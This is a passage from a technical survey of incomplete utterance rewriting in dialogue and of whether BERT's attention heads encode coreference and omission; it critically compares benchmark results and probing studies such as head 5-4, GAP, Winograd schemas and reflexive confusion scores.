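On REWRITE, 68.4% of RAU's rewritten lines matched the annotators' version exactly, compared with 66.4% for RUN with BERT. The difference is about 40 of the 2,000 dialogues, and Zhang and colleagues report it as statistically significant. However, *Incomplete Utterance Rewriting as Sequential Greedy Tagging* (Chen, 2023) lists RUN at 67.7%, a figure taken from another group's paper. By that figure, RAU's lead is only about 14 dialogues.

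Exact match accepts only one word order, even though in Chinese "Shenzhen" could just as naturally follow "why" as precede it. For RESTORATION-200K, researchers therefore also use restoration scores, which count only stretches of text containing at least one word brought in from the context. F1 covers single words, F2 pairs of neighbouring words and F3 triples. Each score combines precision (the share of the system's stretches that are right) with recall (the share of the right stretches that the system produced). Moving "Shenzhen" after "why" leaves F1 unchanged but lowers F2 and F3, so comparing the scores roughly separates finding the missing words from putting them in the right place.

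RUN and RAU both combine BERT-base with a U-Net, but the main difference is that RUN compares word vectors while RAU uses attention weights. On RESTORATION-200K, RAU scores 1.3 points higher in F1, 1.5 in F2 and 1.9 in F3, though Zhang and colleagues don't mark these differences as significant. The last layer's attention weights seem to contain about as much usable information for this task as the model's final vectors, and possibly a little more.

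A later system casts doubt on the advantage of using attention weights. In *RSMLP*, Liu, Jiang and Wang (2025) objected that the U-Nets in RUN and RAU slow down rewriting, and replaced them with a few small, fully connected layers. Their system takes BERT's output vectors as input instead of its attention weights. It reaches 67.9% on REWRITE, and its restoration scores are within 0.3 points of RAU's. When they removed the added layers and kept little more than BERT and the similarity measures, exact match was still 65.0%. Most of the performance seems to come from the fine-tuned BERT, with little difference between reading the answer from weights and reading it from vectors.

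Other researchers criticised the editing grid. Chen places RAU in the same paradigm as RUN and argues that the generally low restoration scores show that earlier BERT-based systems are poor at extracting what they need from the context. His own system, SGT, uses the same size of BERT but labels stretches of the dialogue A, B, C and so on, in the order they should appear in the rewritten line. Its F1 on RESTORATION-200K is only 1.2 points higher than RAU's, but its F2 and F3 are more than 11 points higher. This suggests that BERT could supply much better information about order than the grid could use. The grid cannot record which of two phrases comes first when both belong in the same place, a weakness that Liu and colleagues had already acknowledged in RUN.

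*Multi-Granularity Information Interaction Framework for Incomplete Utterance Rewriting* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) kept the grid but added a component that identifies which earlier lines are relevant. The model is then more likely to insert or substitute words from those lines. This raised the restoration scores about one point above RAU's, which suggests that word-by-word comparison sometimes takes words from the wrong line.

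By 2025, systems that write the whole line had overtaken those that only label words. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Incomplete Utterance Rewriting with Editing Operation Guidance and Utterance Augmentation*, fine-tuned BART, a model pretrained for generating text, and reached 70.5% on REWRITE. Adding edit labels to guide the generation, information about grammar and more training data raised the score to 79.9%. Cao and colleagues criticise labelling methods for producing ungrammatical or incomplete lines. They also tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 with five examples in the prompt, and it matched the annotators in 35.7% of cases. They attribute the low score to incomplete rewriting and invented content, though a general model also has little chance to learn the annotators' preferred wording from only five examples.

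| System | What it reads from the language model | Exact match, REWRITE | F1 / F2 / F3, RESTORATION-200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUN (2020) | BERT's word vectors | 66.4 | 68.6 / 56.0 / 47.7 |
| RAU (2022) | BERT's last-layer attention weights | 68.4 | 69.9 / 57.5 / 49.6 |
| SGT (2023) | BERT's word vectors | 67.4 | 71.1 / 69.0 / 60.9 |
| RSMLP (2025) | BERT's word vectors | 67.9 | 69.6 / 57.3 / 49.7 |
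| BART, fine-tuned | Generated text | 70.5 | 62.4 / 53.3 / 47.1 |
| BART with edit labels (2025) | Generated text | 79.9 | 72.5 / 63.7 / 57.8 |

Chen and the RSMLP paper both describe RAU as extracting coreference and ellipsis from attention weights. Neither paper examines the heads to check this.

### Is the last layer special?

Zhang and colleagues write that they chose the last layer because it gave the best result. To compare layers, they built versions of RAU that took their attention weights from elsewhere in BERT and tested them on RESTORATION-200K. In the table, BLEU-2 measures how much the whole rewritten line overlaps with the annotators' version in single words and word pairs.

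| Weights that the U-Net receives | F1 | F2 | F3 | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 | 69.9 | 57.5 | 49.6 | 89.6 |
| Layer 6 | 69.9 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 86.2 |
| Layer 1 | 58.8 | 44.3 | 35.2 | 83.8 |
| Layers 6 and 12 | 70.8 | 57.5 | 49.1 | 87.2 |
| Layers 1, 6 and 12 | 70.7 | 58.0 | 50.0 | 87.0 |
| All twelve layers | 70.2 | 57.0 | 48.5 | 87.9 |
| Layer 12, heads 1–6 only | 70.2 | 57.1 | 48.7 | 89.2 |

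They conclude that all scores fall as the layer gets lower, and that the last layer contains enough information for the task. The results support the second conclusion, since adding other layers raises the restoration scores by less than a point and lowers BLEU-2. The first needs a correction, because layers 12 and 6 have the same F1. Layer 6 is just as good at finding the missing words, and layer 12 does better only on word pairs and triples, by 2.2 and 3.3 points. If the last layer is especially good at anything in this experiment, it is putting whole phrases in the right place. That gives some support to the idea that it carries information about order, but rather less to the idea that coreference and omission are concentrated there.

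Even this advantage may simply come from the network's depth. A system that reads only the weights of layer 6 doesn't use the layers above it, so it is in effect a much shallower network. The comparison therefore varies the amount of processing before the weights are computed, and doesn't show that layer 12 of the original BERT was better suited to the task. A fairer test would measure every layer of the same model without retraining it.

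Layer 1 is a useful baseline because its vectors do not yet reflect any context. The U-Net can still combine neighbouring cells, and with layer 1's weights it achieves an F1 of 58.8, compared with 51.0 for Su and colleagues' rewriter, which did not use BERT. Evidently, a good part of the task can be done by matching words without their context and combining the matches with the U-Net. Using layer 12 instead raises F1 by 11 points.

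The version with six heads shows that it matters little which heads are kept. Zhang and colleagues kept the first six by number, and F3 fell by less than a point while F1 rose slightly. They suggest that fine-tuning can move what the model has learned into whichever heads remain. Another possible reason is that the first six heads already contained most of what the other six did. If Zhang and colleagues' explanation is right, a head's behaviour after fine-tuning may reflect where training put the information more than any role the head had before.

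The table gives one score per version and doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. Differences of a few tenths of a point, such as those in F1 between six and twelve heads, could easily be due to chance.

### The statistic over twelve heads

The claim that most heads in the last layer favour coreference and omission comes from a bar chart. Zhang and colleagues computed the average attention weight between pairs of words for each of the twelve heads on the REWRITE development set, separately for coreference, omission and "other". They do not say how many heads they mean by "most" and report no significance test.

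"Omission" here labels a pair of words, consisting of the omitted word where it appears in the context and the word before which it should be inserted. The label applies to a pair because the gap itself contains no word for a head to attend from. In the Shenzhen dialogue, the omission pairs link "Shenzhen" with the first character of "why". A linguist would annotate no grammatical or semantic relation between these words, and the pair only marks where "Shenzhen" should be inserted.

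The category "other" is a weak baseline because it consists of all the pairs labelled None, most of which are unrelated, such as "weather" and "this". A head could easily exceed their average without recognising either relation. Suppose that a context has 18 characters, six of which belong to nouns, and that the last line has six characters. If every character in the last line gives a weight of 0.06 to each noun character in the context and 0.01 to each of the others, all six rows are identical, so the head does not distinguish a pronoun from any other word.

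If the last line contains a two-character pronoun whose antecedent is a two-character noun, the four coreference cells have an average weight of 0.06. Of the other 104 cells, 32 have a weight of 0.06 and 72 have a weight of 0.01, for an average of 0.025. The head only gives more weight to nouns, but it appears to favour coreference by more than two to one. Omitted words also tend to be content words, so the same preference could make the head appear sensitive to omission. Ruling this out would require comparing the antecedent with the other nouns in the context and using distance baselines such as those in the studies of grammatical relations.

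The average for "other" could be higher than in this example. The context contains [SEP] tokens between the speakers' lines, and BERT often gives them large weights. Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether they counted these tokens as "other". If they did, the lead of coreference and omission would be more impressive, because the tokens would raise the average they had to beat.

The success of RAU is better evidence that the weights contain both kinds of relation. The U-Net could not have restored so many words from 24 channels that carried no information about them. But this supports only the claim that a classifier as powerful as a U-Net can be trained to read the relations from all twelve heads together. In tests of RUN without BERT, Liu and colleagues replaced the U-Net with a plain feed-forward network of similar size, and F1 fell from 60.3 to 55.2. So the U-Net can contribute a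 good deal by combining evidence from neighbouring cells, and a correct edit does not imply that any single head had a large weight in the right cell.

### One head and the order of words

The other figure shows one head's weights for the napkin dialogue. The head links "My daughter" with "She", which Zhang and colleagues regard as a sign of semantic ability. It also has high weights between "eat napkins" and the place where those words should go. The researchers attribute these weights to "the head's position detection ability", which finds the current token's place in the correct word order and works together with semantic knowledge.

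A single example cannot establish this interpretation, though it is possible, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it. The pattern has at least three other explanations. The most direct is that it comes from the training target. If the figure shows the fine-tuned model, training taught the system to label exactly these cells Insert. The head may therefore have learned to mark them with a distinctive weight, using any clue that predicts the label.

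One such clue is meaning. Someone who asks "What can I do" usually has a problem, which here is a daughter who eats napkins. A head that links a request for help with the problem would produce high weights in the same cells even if it didn't encode word order.

Repetition is another possible clue. Liu and colleagues attribute RUN's success with omission to "matching anchors", similar words in the context and the last line that indicate where an insertion is likely to belong. If someone asks "Do you like tea?" and then "And do you?", the repeated "do you" shows where "like tea" is missing. A program can find such anchors just by comparing words, but it still needs their positions to decide which side of the anchor the missing words go on.

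RAU also gets information about word order from outside the attention heads. The rows and columns of its image follow the order of the text, and the U-Net's filters process neighbouring cells together, so the U-Net can learn that an insertion goes at the left edge of a phrase even if no head in BERT marks that edge. Liu and colleagues note that RUN relies heavily on the word order of the dialogue, and RAU uses the same layout. Correctly placed insertions in the rewritten line are therefore weak evidence that a particular head tracks position.

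Testing the position hypothesis requires changing the order of the words while keeping the words the same. For example, one could move "What can I do" to another part of the last line and check whether the high weights follow the phrase or stay at the original position. If they follow the phrase, the head is responding mainly to the words in it. One could also collect many dialogues in which the insertion point varies and compare the head with a rule that always picks the first word of the line.

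### Pretraining or fine-tuning?

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the public model bert-base-chinese together with the U-Net. They do not say whether the two figures show the model before or after this training. If the figures show it before, the heads acquired their attention patterns in pretraining, and the figures are evidence about BERT in general. Otherwise, the patterns may come from training on rewritten dialogue. They would then be learned for this task, but would still be more than memorisation, because the dialogues in the development set were not used to fit the weights.

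Kovaleva and colleagues showed that fine-tuning usually changes the last two layers most. They measured the change in each head by the cosine similarity between its attention maps before and after fine-tuning, which is 1 if the maps are identical. After fine-tuning, some heads attended more to nouns and direct objects on three of the seven tasks, and to negation words on another, but these weights were negligible compared with those on [CLS] and [SEP].

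In the classification tasks that Kovaleva and colleagues studied, only the [CLS] row of layer 12 affects the answer. In RAU, however, the U-Net takes every weight between the context and the last line as input, so each of these weights can affect the error directly. This training can adjust only the query and key matrices in layer 12. It would probably change the attention weights more than the classification tasks did, and move them toward the edit labels.

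Training on rewriting can also produce such a pattern without BERT. Su and colleagues trained a Transformer on their dataset, without pretraining it on other text, and published the attention weights for a dialogue about the footballer Lionel Messi. The speaker asks how tall Messi is, and then whether "he" or Cristiano Ronaldo is the best player. The model linked "he" strongly with "Messi" and more weakly with "player". This is again a single example, but it closely resembles the link between "She" and "My daughter", and here the link must have come from the rewriting task.

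Pretraining does help, however. Adding BERT to RUN raised exact match on REWRITE from 53.8% to 66.4%, a far larger gain than any from reading attention weights instead of vectors. When Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from random values instead of its pretrained ones, accuracy dropped from 92.0% to 80.5% on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and from 84.4% to 49.5% on deciding whether a sentence answers a question. Pretrained BERT therefore contains knowledge that fine-tuning alone does not supply. But that knowledge could be anywhere in the network, and the layer comparison suggests that much of what is needed to find the missing words is already available by layer 6.

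Two fairly simple experiments could separate the contributions of pretraining and fine-tuning. The first would compute the averages for the twelve heads on bert-base-chinese as downloaded, then again after fine-tuning. The second would keep BERT's parameters fixed and train only the U-Net. If the system still restored most of the missing words, the last layer's weights would have contained the relations from the start. If it restored far fewer, fine-tuning would have put the relations there or made them readable. Zhang and colleagues report neither experiment, so their results establish only that the last layer can be trained to carry these relations. Studies that left BERT's weights unchanged are needed to decide whether pretrained heads link pronouns to antecedents.

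## Coreference: which heads link a pronoun to what it refers to

In Google's released English BERT, the head that best links expressions that refer to the same thing is in layer 5. Coreference is easiest to read from that model's vectors around layer 9. Zhang and colleagues reported coreference in most heads in layer 12 of a Chinese BERT. These results conflict less than they seem to because they come from different measurements, but each measurement also picks up simpler relations that often coincide with coreference.

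### Repetition, agreement and bridging

A repeated noun or name usually refers to the same thing as before, so a head that only matches words finds many correct antecedents. *Mind the GAP* (Webster, Recasens and colleagues, 2018) points out that such easy cases greatly outnumber ambiguous pronouns in OntoNotes, the most widely used coreference corpus. Matching fails in "Ann's sister phoned Ben's sister", where the same word stands for two women.

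Pronouns also agree with their antecedents in gender and number. A head that links "she" to the nearest woman's name will often be right without tracking who is meant. This fails in one of Webster and colleagues' examples, where Fujisawa joins Mari Motohashi's team and moves back to Kitami, "where she had spent her junior days". Both candidates are women, and the reader has to infer that the person moving back is the one who used to live there. Agreement also connects words that do not corefer, such as a verb and its subject.

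In bridging, an expression depends on an earlier one for its meaning but refers to something else. Pandit and Hou (2021), in *Probing for Bridging Inference in Transformer Language Models*, give the example of a text about Poland's shift away from socialism that later mentions restructuring "the economy". The reader takes this to mean Poland's economy, which is a different thing from Poland itself. In a harder example, a news item reports that Robert Ehrlich resigned as chairman of a company called Delmed. A later sentence says that "Mr. Ehrlich" stays on as "a consultant". "Mr. Ehrlich" corefers with the earlier name, while "a consultant" is a bridge to Delmed, which the later sentence doesn't mention.

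### Head 5-4

Clark and colleagues tested BERT's heads on coreference data from OntoNotes, cutting each document to 128 tokens. They computed the hit rate from the main word of each mention (an expression that refers to something) to the main words of its antecedents. The table gives the percent correct for the best head and three simple methods.

| Method | All | Pronouns | Names | Other nouns |
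|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mention | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Nearest mention with the same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Rule system | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| Head 5-4 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |

The rule system looks for a mention with identical wording, then for one with the same main word, then for one that agrees in number, gender and person, and finally accepts any mention. It stops at the first test that produces a match and takes the nearest matching mention. A neural network built for coreference reached 83%, though on full documents and with a different way of finding mentions.

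Head 5-4 finds the right antecedent for 64% of pronouns. Nearness alone cannot explain this, since the nearest mention is right only 27% of the time. Repetition could explain much more of it. Choosing an earlier mention with the same main word works for 47% of pronouns, because the antecedent of "she" may be an earlier "she". If head 5-4 got all of those right, it would need to get only about a third of the rest right (17 of every 53) to reach 64%. Clark and colleagues do not report how often the head links a pronoun to a name or a noun, which is what most people would mean by resolving a pronoun.

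The rule system scores slightly better than the head in every column, so repetition, agreement and nearness together are enough to reach a score this high. That does not prove that the head uses them. The head's lead over word matching is largest for nouns other than names, at 18 points, and Clark and colleagues suggest that it can match synonyms. Similar meaning is a better clue than identical spelling, but a head that relied on it would still link two different doctors if the text called one of them a physician.

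### Pronouns that simple cues cannot settle

Webster and colleagues built their corpus, GAP, to make these shortcuts less useful. It has 4,454 passages from Wikipedia, each with a pronoun and two names of the same gender, and half of the pronouns are feminine. In most passages the pronoun refers to one of the two names, the first about as often as the second.

They then used the corpus to examine an English-to-German translation model, whose English side has six layers of eight heads each. For each head, they chose the name that gave the most weight to the pronoun. They scored these choices by F1 over pronoun-name pairs.

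| Way of choosing the name | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 41.5 |
| Nearest to the pronoun | 46.4 |
| Best single head | 55.0 |
| Three heads combined | 56.2 |
| Nearest in the grammatical structure | 59.7 |
| Same grammatical role as the pronoun | 65.2 |

The best head was in the fourth of the six layers, and the second best, which scored 52.9, was in the sixth. All the others scored between 43.8 and 49.4, about as well as choosing the nearest name. Webster and colleagues conclude that the signal is concentrated in a few heads in the deep layers. They also found that the heads that specialise in coreference differ from one trained model to another, so their positions are little help in finding such heads in BERT.

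The best head clearly does more than favour nearby names, but a simple grammatical rule, that a subject pronoun refers to the nearest subject and an object pronoun to the nearest object, scores ten points higher. Webster and colleagues find it promising that the head and the rule succeed on different examples. But in their figures, the rule failed on 29.7% of the examples, and the head was right on only 45% of those (13.4% of all examples), which is roughly chance. A classifier they trained on all the cues, including the heads, did about as well as the grammatical rule alone.

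*Attention Is (not) All You Need for Commonsense Reasoning* (Klein and Nabi, 2019) tests BERT itself on even harder pronouns, using Winograd schemas, sentences in which changing one word changes what the pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small", "it" is the suitcase, but if "small" is changed to "big", "it" is the trophy. Gender, number and distance are the same in both versions. For each of the 144 heads in BERT-base, Klein and Nabi compared the attention weights between the pronoun and the two candidates and kept only the larger one. They then added up the kept weights for each candidate and chose the candidate with the higher total. This method was right on 60.3% of 273 schemas, or about 165, compared with about 137 for guessing.

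The result did not carry over to a multilingual BERT. Tikhonov and Ryabinin (2021), in *It's All in the Heads*, applied the same method to 3,961 similar problems in six languages. It was right on 51.6% of them, and on 52.3% of the 2,325 in English. They also trained a linear classifier on the weights of all the heads in one language and tested it on the others. Its average accuracy ranged from 49.6% to 54.2%, depending on the training language. The comparison with Klein and Nabi's result is not exact, since both the model and the English problems differ from theirs. The 16 Chinese problems are too few to support a conclusion about Chinese.

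Attention weights therefore seem to do well on coreference mainly where simpler cues are available. Klein and Nabi's result suggests that the English model's weights contain a little information beyond those cues. But the result comes from all 144 heads together, so it doesn't show which of them contributed.

### The confusion score for reflexives

For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", grammar narrows the choice of antecedent. In "the lord that can hurt the prince could comfort himself", only the lord can be the antecedent, although the prince is closer and has the same gender. Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, used such sentences to test whether BERT's attention follows the grammar. They measured how the reflexive's attention is divided among the candidates with a "confusion score":

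$$\text{confusion}_l = -\log_2 \frac{a_l(\text{antecedent})}{\sum_{c} a_l(c)}$$

Here *a<sub>l</sub>*(*c*) is the attention weight from the reflexive to candidate *c*, averaged over the twelve heads of layer *l*. The sum runs over all candidates, including the antecedent. The score is 0 if the antecedent gets all the weight that goes to candidates. If that weight is split evenly, the score is 1 for two candidates and 1.58 for three.

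Lin and colleagues generated 10,000 sentences of each type and averaged the scores over all layers of BERT-base. The last column of the table converts each score back into the antecedent's share of the weight. The lord counts as the antecedent in every sentence, although "himself" could also refer to the wizard in the first and fifth.

| Sentence | Even split | Score | Antecedent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
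| the lord could comfort the wizard by himself | 1 | 1.01 | 50% |
| the lord could comfort the witch by himself | 1 | 0.92 | 53% |
| the lord that can hurt the prince could comfort himself | 1 | 0.99 | 50% |
| the lord that can hurt the princess could comfort himself | 1 | 0.89 | 54% |
| the lord that can hurt the prince could comfort the wizard by himself | 1.58 | 1.57 | 34% |
| the lord that can hurt the princess could comfort the witch by himself | 1.58 | 1.39 | 38% |

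The sentence with the prince is the best test of grammar, and its attention is split evenly. Replacing the prince with a princess moves only about four percentage points of attention to the lord. So gender has a small effect on average attention, and grammatical structure has almost none. Structure did have a slight effect in a statistical model fitted to all the scores, where a rival of the same gender added 0.60 to the score if grammar allowed it as an antecedent and 0.57 if grammar ruled it out. In their survey, Rogers and colleagues describe the weights as close to uniform, with some sensitivity to the type of distractor.

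A general tendency to attend to nearby words may hide some preference for the right noun, "lord", which is farther from "himself" than "prince" is.

Averaging across heads can also hide a specialised head. Suppose that eleven heads in a layer each give 0.10 of their attention to each of two candidates, while one head gives 0.30 to the antecedent and 0.03 to the other candidate, a ratio of ten to one. The layer's totals are then 1.40 and 1.13, which give the antecedent a share of 55% and the layer a score of 0.85, only slightly better than the scores Lin and colleagues measured with a witch or a princess. Their results are therefore compatible with a specialised head like 5-4, but make it unlikely that most heads in BERT give much more attention to the antecedents of reflexives than to other candidates.

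In the statistical model, confusion fell with depth by about 0.03 per layer, or 0.33 from layer 1 to layer 12. A drop of 0.33 multiplies the antecedent's share by about 1.26, for example from 45% to 57%. This trend is a straight line fitted to averages, so it gives no separate estimate for any head in layer 12.

### Early links and late vectors

Studies of BERT's vectors place coreference later in the network than head 5-4. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained classifiers to decide whether two mentions corefer, using only the vectors of the two mentions and keeping BERT's parameters fixed. They estimated which layers mattered by letting the classifier learn how much of each layer to use, and separately by adding one layer at a time and recording the improvement. Both methods put parts of speech first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies,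 semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference. These results are for the larger, 24-layer BERT, but the order was generally the same in BERT-base.

Even so, many examples needed few layers. Tenney and colleagues found that most of the improvement came in the first few, and they attribute this to "heuristic shortcuts". In "he saw the hurt man, but he went around him", the classifier for BERT-base linked the two occurrences of "he", and linked "him" to "the hurt man", using only the word vectors that enter layer 1. It needed several more layers to identify which mentions did not corefer. In "he would not stop to help him either", it identified "he" and "him" as different people at layer 8, just after identifying the role of "to help him".

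The clearest figures for single layers are in Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*. They measured how much a layer's vectors shorten the message needed to transmit the correct yes-or-no answers. Each answer takes one bit without the vectors. A classifier that uses the vectors can predict most answers, so the message needs bits only for training the classifier and correcting its errors. A compression of 4 means the message is a quarter of its original length. Layer 0 refers to the vectors that enter layer 1.

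| Layer of BERT-base | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression for coreference | 2.74 | 3.29 | 3.59 | 3.76 | 4.14 | 4.43 | 4.58 | 4.49 | 4.32 | 4.09 |

The vectors can be most informative at layer 9 even though the best head is in layer 5, because attention weights describe only one layer, while vectors accumulate the results of all the layers so far. If head 5-4 copies information about "Ann" to the position of "she", later layers can keep it without attending to "Ann" again and combine it with further evidence.

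This explains how both results can be true, but the numbers are no evidence that head 5-4 plays a special role. Compression rises by 0.17 in layer 5, slightly less than the average of 0.20 for the first nine layers. The largest gains are in layers 4 and 8, at about 0.3 each. Many parts of the network seem to contribute to a gradual buildup of coreference information.

The two kinds of study also set different tasks. Clark and colleagues considered only mentions that have an antecedent, and a head succeeded if it found one. The classifiers also had to reject false pairs, and Tenney and colleagues' examples suggest that this takes the most layers. A classifier can also recognise coreference between two mentions that never attend to each other. If both have taken in the same information from the rest of the sentence, their vectors may be similar enough for the classifier to detect the link.

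Separate evidence suggests that pronoun vectors carry information about the antecedent. *Picking BERT's Brain* (2020) compared the pattern of similarities among BERT's pronoun vectors with two artificial patterns, one built from the antecedents and one from the other noun in each sentence. BERT's pattern was significantly closer to the one built from the antecedents. Word position cannot explain the difference, because the materials included both ordinary and reflexive pronouns. The antecedent is Ann in "Ann thinks Eve admires her" but Eve in "Ann thinks Eve admires herself", even though the names are in the same positions.

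The layer at which coreference appears in BERT depends on the examples used to test it. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) repeated Tenney and colleagues' layer-by-layer test with BERT-base and sorted the examples by the distance between the words involved. The estimated layer for coreference rose when they included more distant pairs. By changing the mix of distances, they could put the seven tasks they studied in 196 different orders. Coreference may therefore appear late partly because mentions tend to be far apart.

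Fayyaz and colleagues object to the first of Tenney and colleagues' methods because how much a classifier uses each layer also depends on the length of that layer's vectors. They found only minor differences in length in BERT, so the objection matters more for other models. But their own measure makes the order look much less distinct, with semantic roles peaking at layer 7, grammatical dependencies at layer 8 and coreference at layer 9. This suggests that coreference is easiest to extract in the upper middle layers, barely later than grammar, and is harder to extract by layer 12.

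Other languages show a similar decline. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, ran comparable tests on a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, with coreference among the tasks. The classifiers used layers between 5 and 9 most, and the final layers less. Both de Vries and colleagues and Fayyaz and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which requires the last layers to recover particular tokens.

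### Heads in layer 12

Heads in the last layer compute their weights from the output of layer 11, which still contains plenty of information about coreference. Its compression is 4.32, well above the 3.59 available to head 5-4, so there is no obvious obstacle to a good coreference head in layer 12. Clark and colleagues don't show whether pretrained BERT has one, because they report only the best of its 144 heads. Their result implies that no head in layer 12 scores above 65% on their test, but one could score 60% or 20%.

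Of these researchers, only Pandit and Hou name particular heads in the last layer, and they were looking for bridging. They ran pretrained BERT-base on news articles with 622 bridging expressions and measured what share of each expression's attention went to its antecedent, and what share of the antecedent's attention went to the expression. The signals were generally strongest in the upper layers, and six heads stood out: 5-1, 9-12, 11-3, 12-2, 12-3 and 12-4. The signals weakened as the expression and its antecedent got farther apart.

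To see how useful the six heads were, Pandit and Hou added up the heads' weights and chose the candidate with the highest total. This was right for 20.15% of 531 expressions, whereas guessing would be right about 5% of the time, with an average of 22 candidates. They also tested the whole model by inserting "of" and a masked word after the expression, as in "the economy of [MASK]", and choosing the candidate to which BERT gave the highest probability. That was right for 31.64%, so the six heads seem to capture only part of the information the model can supply.

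The total includes heads from three other layers, so these figures do not isolate the three heads in layer 12. Pandit and Hou also selected the heads by their signals on the same corpus and did not compare them with a rule that chooses the nearest candidate. Their measure ignores special tokens, so it may overrate heads that attend mostly to [SEP].

Their examples suggest that the heads may link words with related meanings. Closely related pairs, such as "disease" and "infection" or "house" and "basement", were easy, while "Delmed" and "consultant" were hard, as were "OPEC" and the "pool" of oil production that its members share. A head that links related words could also raise the averages that Zhang and colleagues computed for coreference and omission, since a missing phrase is often related in meaning to the words around the gap.

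In pretrained English models, a classifier can read coreference from the output of layer 12 about as well as from layer 7, and at least three of layer 12's heads may favour nouns with related meanings. But no result here shows that any head in layer 12 finds the antecedents of pronouns better than rules based on repetition, agreement and nearness would. Fine-tuning could weaken or strengthen what the layer encodes about coreference. When Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the compression for coreference at layer 12 dropped from 4.09 to 3.67. Training on rewritten dialogue could well strengthen the links between pronouns and antecedents.

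## Omission: how a head can point to words that are not there

Coreference connects two expressions that are both in the text, so a link from "she" to "daughter" corresponds to a specific cell in a head's grid of weights. An omitted phrase appears in the text at most once, where someone said it earlier. The gap it leaves has no token, so researchers have to choose another token to represent it.

### Kinds of omission

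Chinese and Japanese speakers often drop a pronoun when the listener can work out who or what they mean. *Transformer-GCRF* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who asks whether their grandfather has taken his medicine. The reply is 吃了, literally "took", with no word for "he". In a Japanese example from *Pseudo Zero Pronoun Resolution Improves Zero Anaphora Resolution* (Konno, Kiyono and colleagues, 2021), a criminal's weapon turns up in a victim's room. The next sentence is only "seems to have used a hammer", and the reader has to infer that the criminal used it.

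English has several forms of ellipsis, which differ in what they leave behind:

| Kind | Example | Missing words | What remains at the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb phrase ellipsis | Ann reads novels, and Ben does too | read novels | "does" |
| Sluicing | Ann is reading something, but I don't know what | Ann is reading | "what" |
| Noun phrase ellipsis | Ann read two long novels and Ben read three | long novels | "three" |
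| Gapping | Ann reads novels and Ben poems | reads | nothing |

In the first three kinds, a remaining word signals the gap. *No, they did not* (2022) tests how language models handle replies in dialogue, and it relies on such words. For example, "No, he didn't" can answer "The nurse adopted a rescue dog" because "didn't" stands for the whole missing phrase. Gapping and dropped pronouns leave no such marker, and gapping is easy to overlook. Rassin, Goldberg and Tsarfaty found in *Conjunct Resolution in the Face of Verbal Omissions* (2023) that grammar parsers misread "Josh likes wine and Jane water", taking "Jane water" for something that Josh likes. People without training in linguistics often didn't realise that a verb was missing.

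A text can also leave information unsaid without a gap in the grammar. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) gives the example of a text about a company leader called Mark, in which most employees "can imagine no other leader". The reader adds "than Mark". GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests, groups ellipsis with this kind of implicit content, separate from pronouns. A head cannot link a dropped expression to an antecedent if the text does not contain one. In the training part of the Japanese corpus that Konno and colleagues used, about 32% of the dropped expressions referred to something outside the text, such as the author or the reader.

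"Omission" in dialogue rewriting is broader than ellipsis in grammar because it covers everything an annotator inserts. *Two-stage Incomplete Utterance Rewriting on Editing Operation* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a conversation about who played Batman, in which "It is he who acted" becomes "It is Ben Affleck who acted as Batman". The original line is a complete sentence, but "as Batman" still counts as an omission. A head that does well on Zhang and colleagues' omission pairs may therefore connect a line with the topic of the conversation and have little to do with grammatical gaps.

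### A gap has no row

A missing word has no query, key or value, so the attention matrix has no row showing where it attends and no column showing what attends to it. Any sign of the gap has to appear in the row or column of a word that is present, usually a neighbour. Yang and colleagues label each word with the pronoun dropped before it, if any, and Zhang and colleagues likewise pair the omitted word with the word that should follow it.

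Suppose the question about the medicine is just 爷爷吃药了吗 ("Has Grandfather taken the medicine?") and the answer is 吃了. The table shows the two rows of the answer for an invented head. 爷爷 and the particles 了吗 count as one word each to keep the table small.

| Row | 爷爷 (Grandfather) | 吃 (take) | 药 (medicine) | 了吗 (particles) | 吃 (answer) | 了 (answer) | [CLS] + [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
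| 吃 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 了 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The missing subject belongs before 吃, so its omission pair is the cell with a weight of 0.40. This is more than three times 0.12, the average weight of the other seven cells between the answer and the question.

But 吃 may attend to "Grandfather" for reasons unrelated to the omitted subject. The head may link any verb to a person who could perform the action. Changing the answer to 我吃了 ("I took it"), which has a subject, would test this. If the weight on "Grandfather" stays at 0.40, the head is not responding to the omission.

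The repeated verb is another possible cause. In a deep layer, the vector at "Grandfather" may carry some information about the verb in the question, so the head may partly be matching the second 吃 to the first. An answer with a different verb would test that. The head might also favour the first noun of the previous line, in which case the weight should move when the question starts with someone else.

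The answer also omits the medicine. If the row for 吃 has to represent both omitted words, more weight on "Grandfather" leaves less for "medicine". The weights also don't show that "Grandfather" belongs before the verb and "medicine" after it.

Konno and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the gap a token. They add a short query to the end of the text, consisting of a mask token, a label for the missing role (such as subject or object) and the verb. A fine-tuned Japanese BERT then gives each token *t* a score:

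$$s_t = (W_1 h_t + b_1) \cdot (W_2 h_{\text{mask}} + b_2)$$

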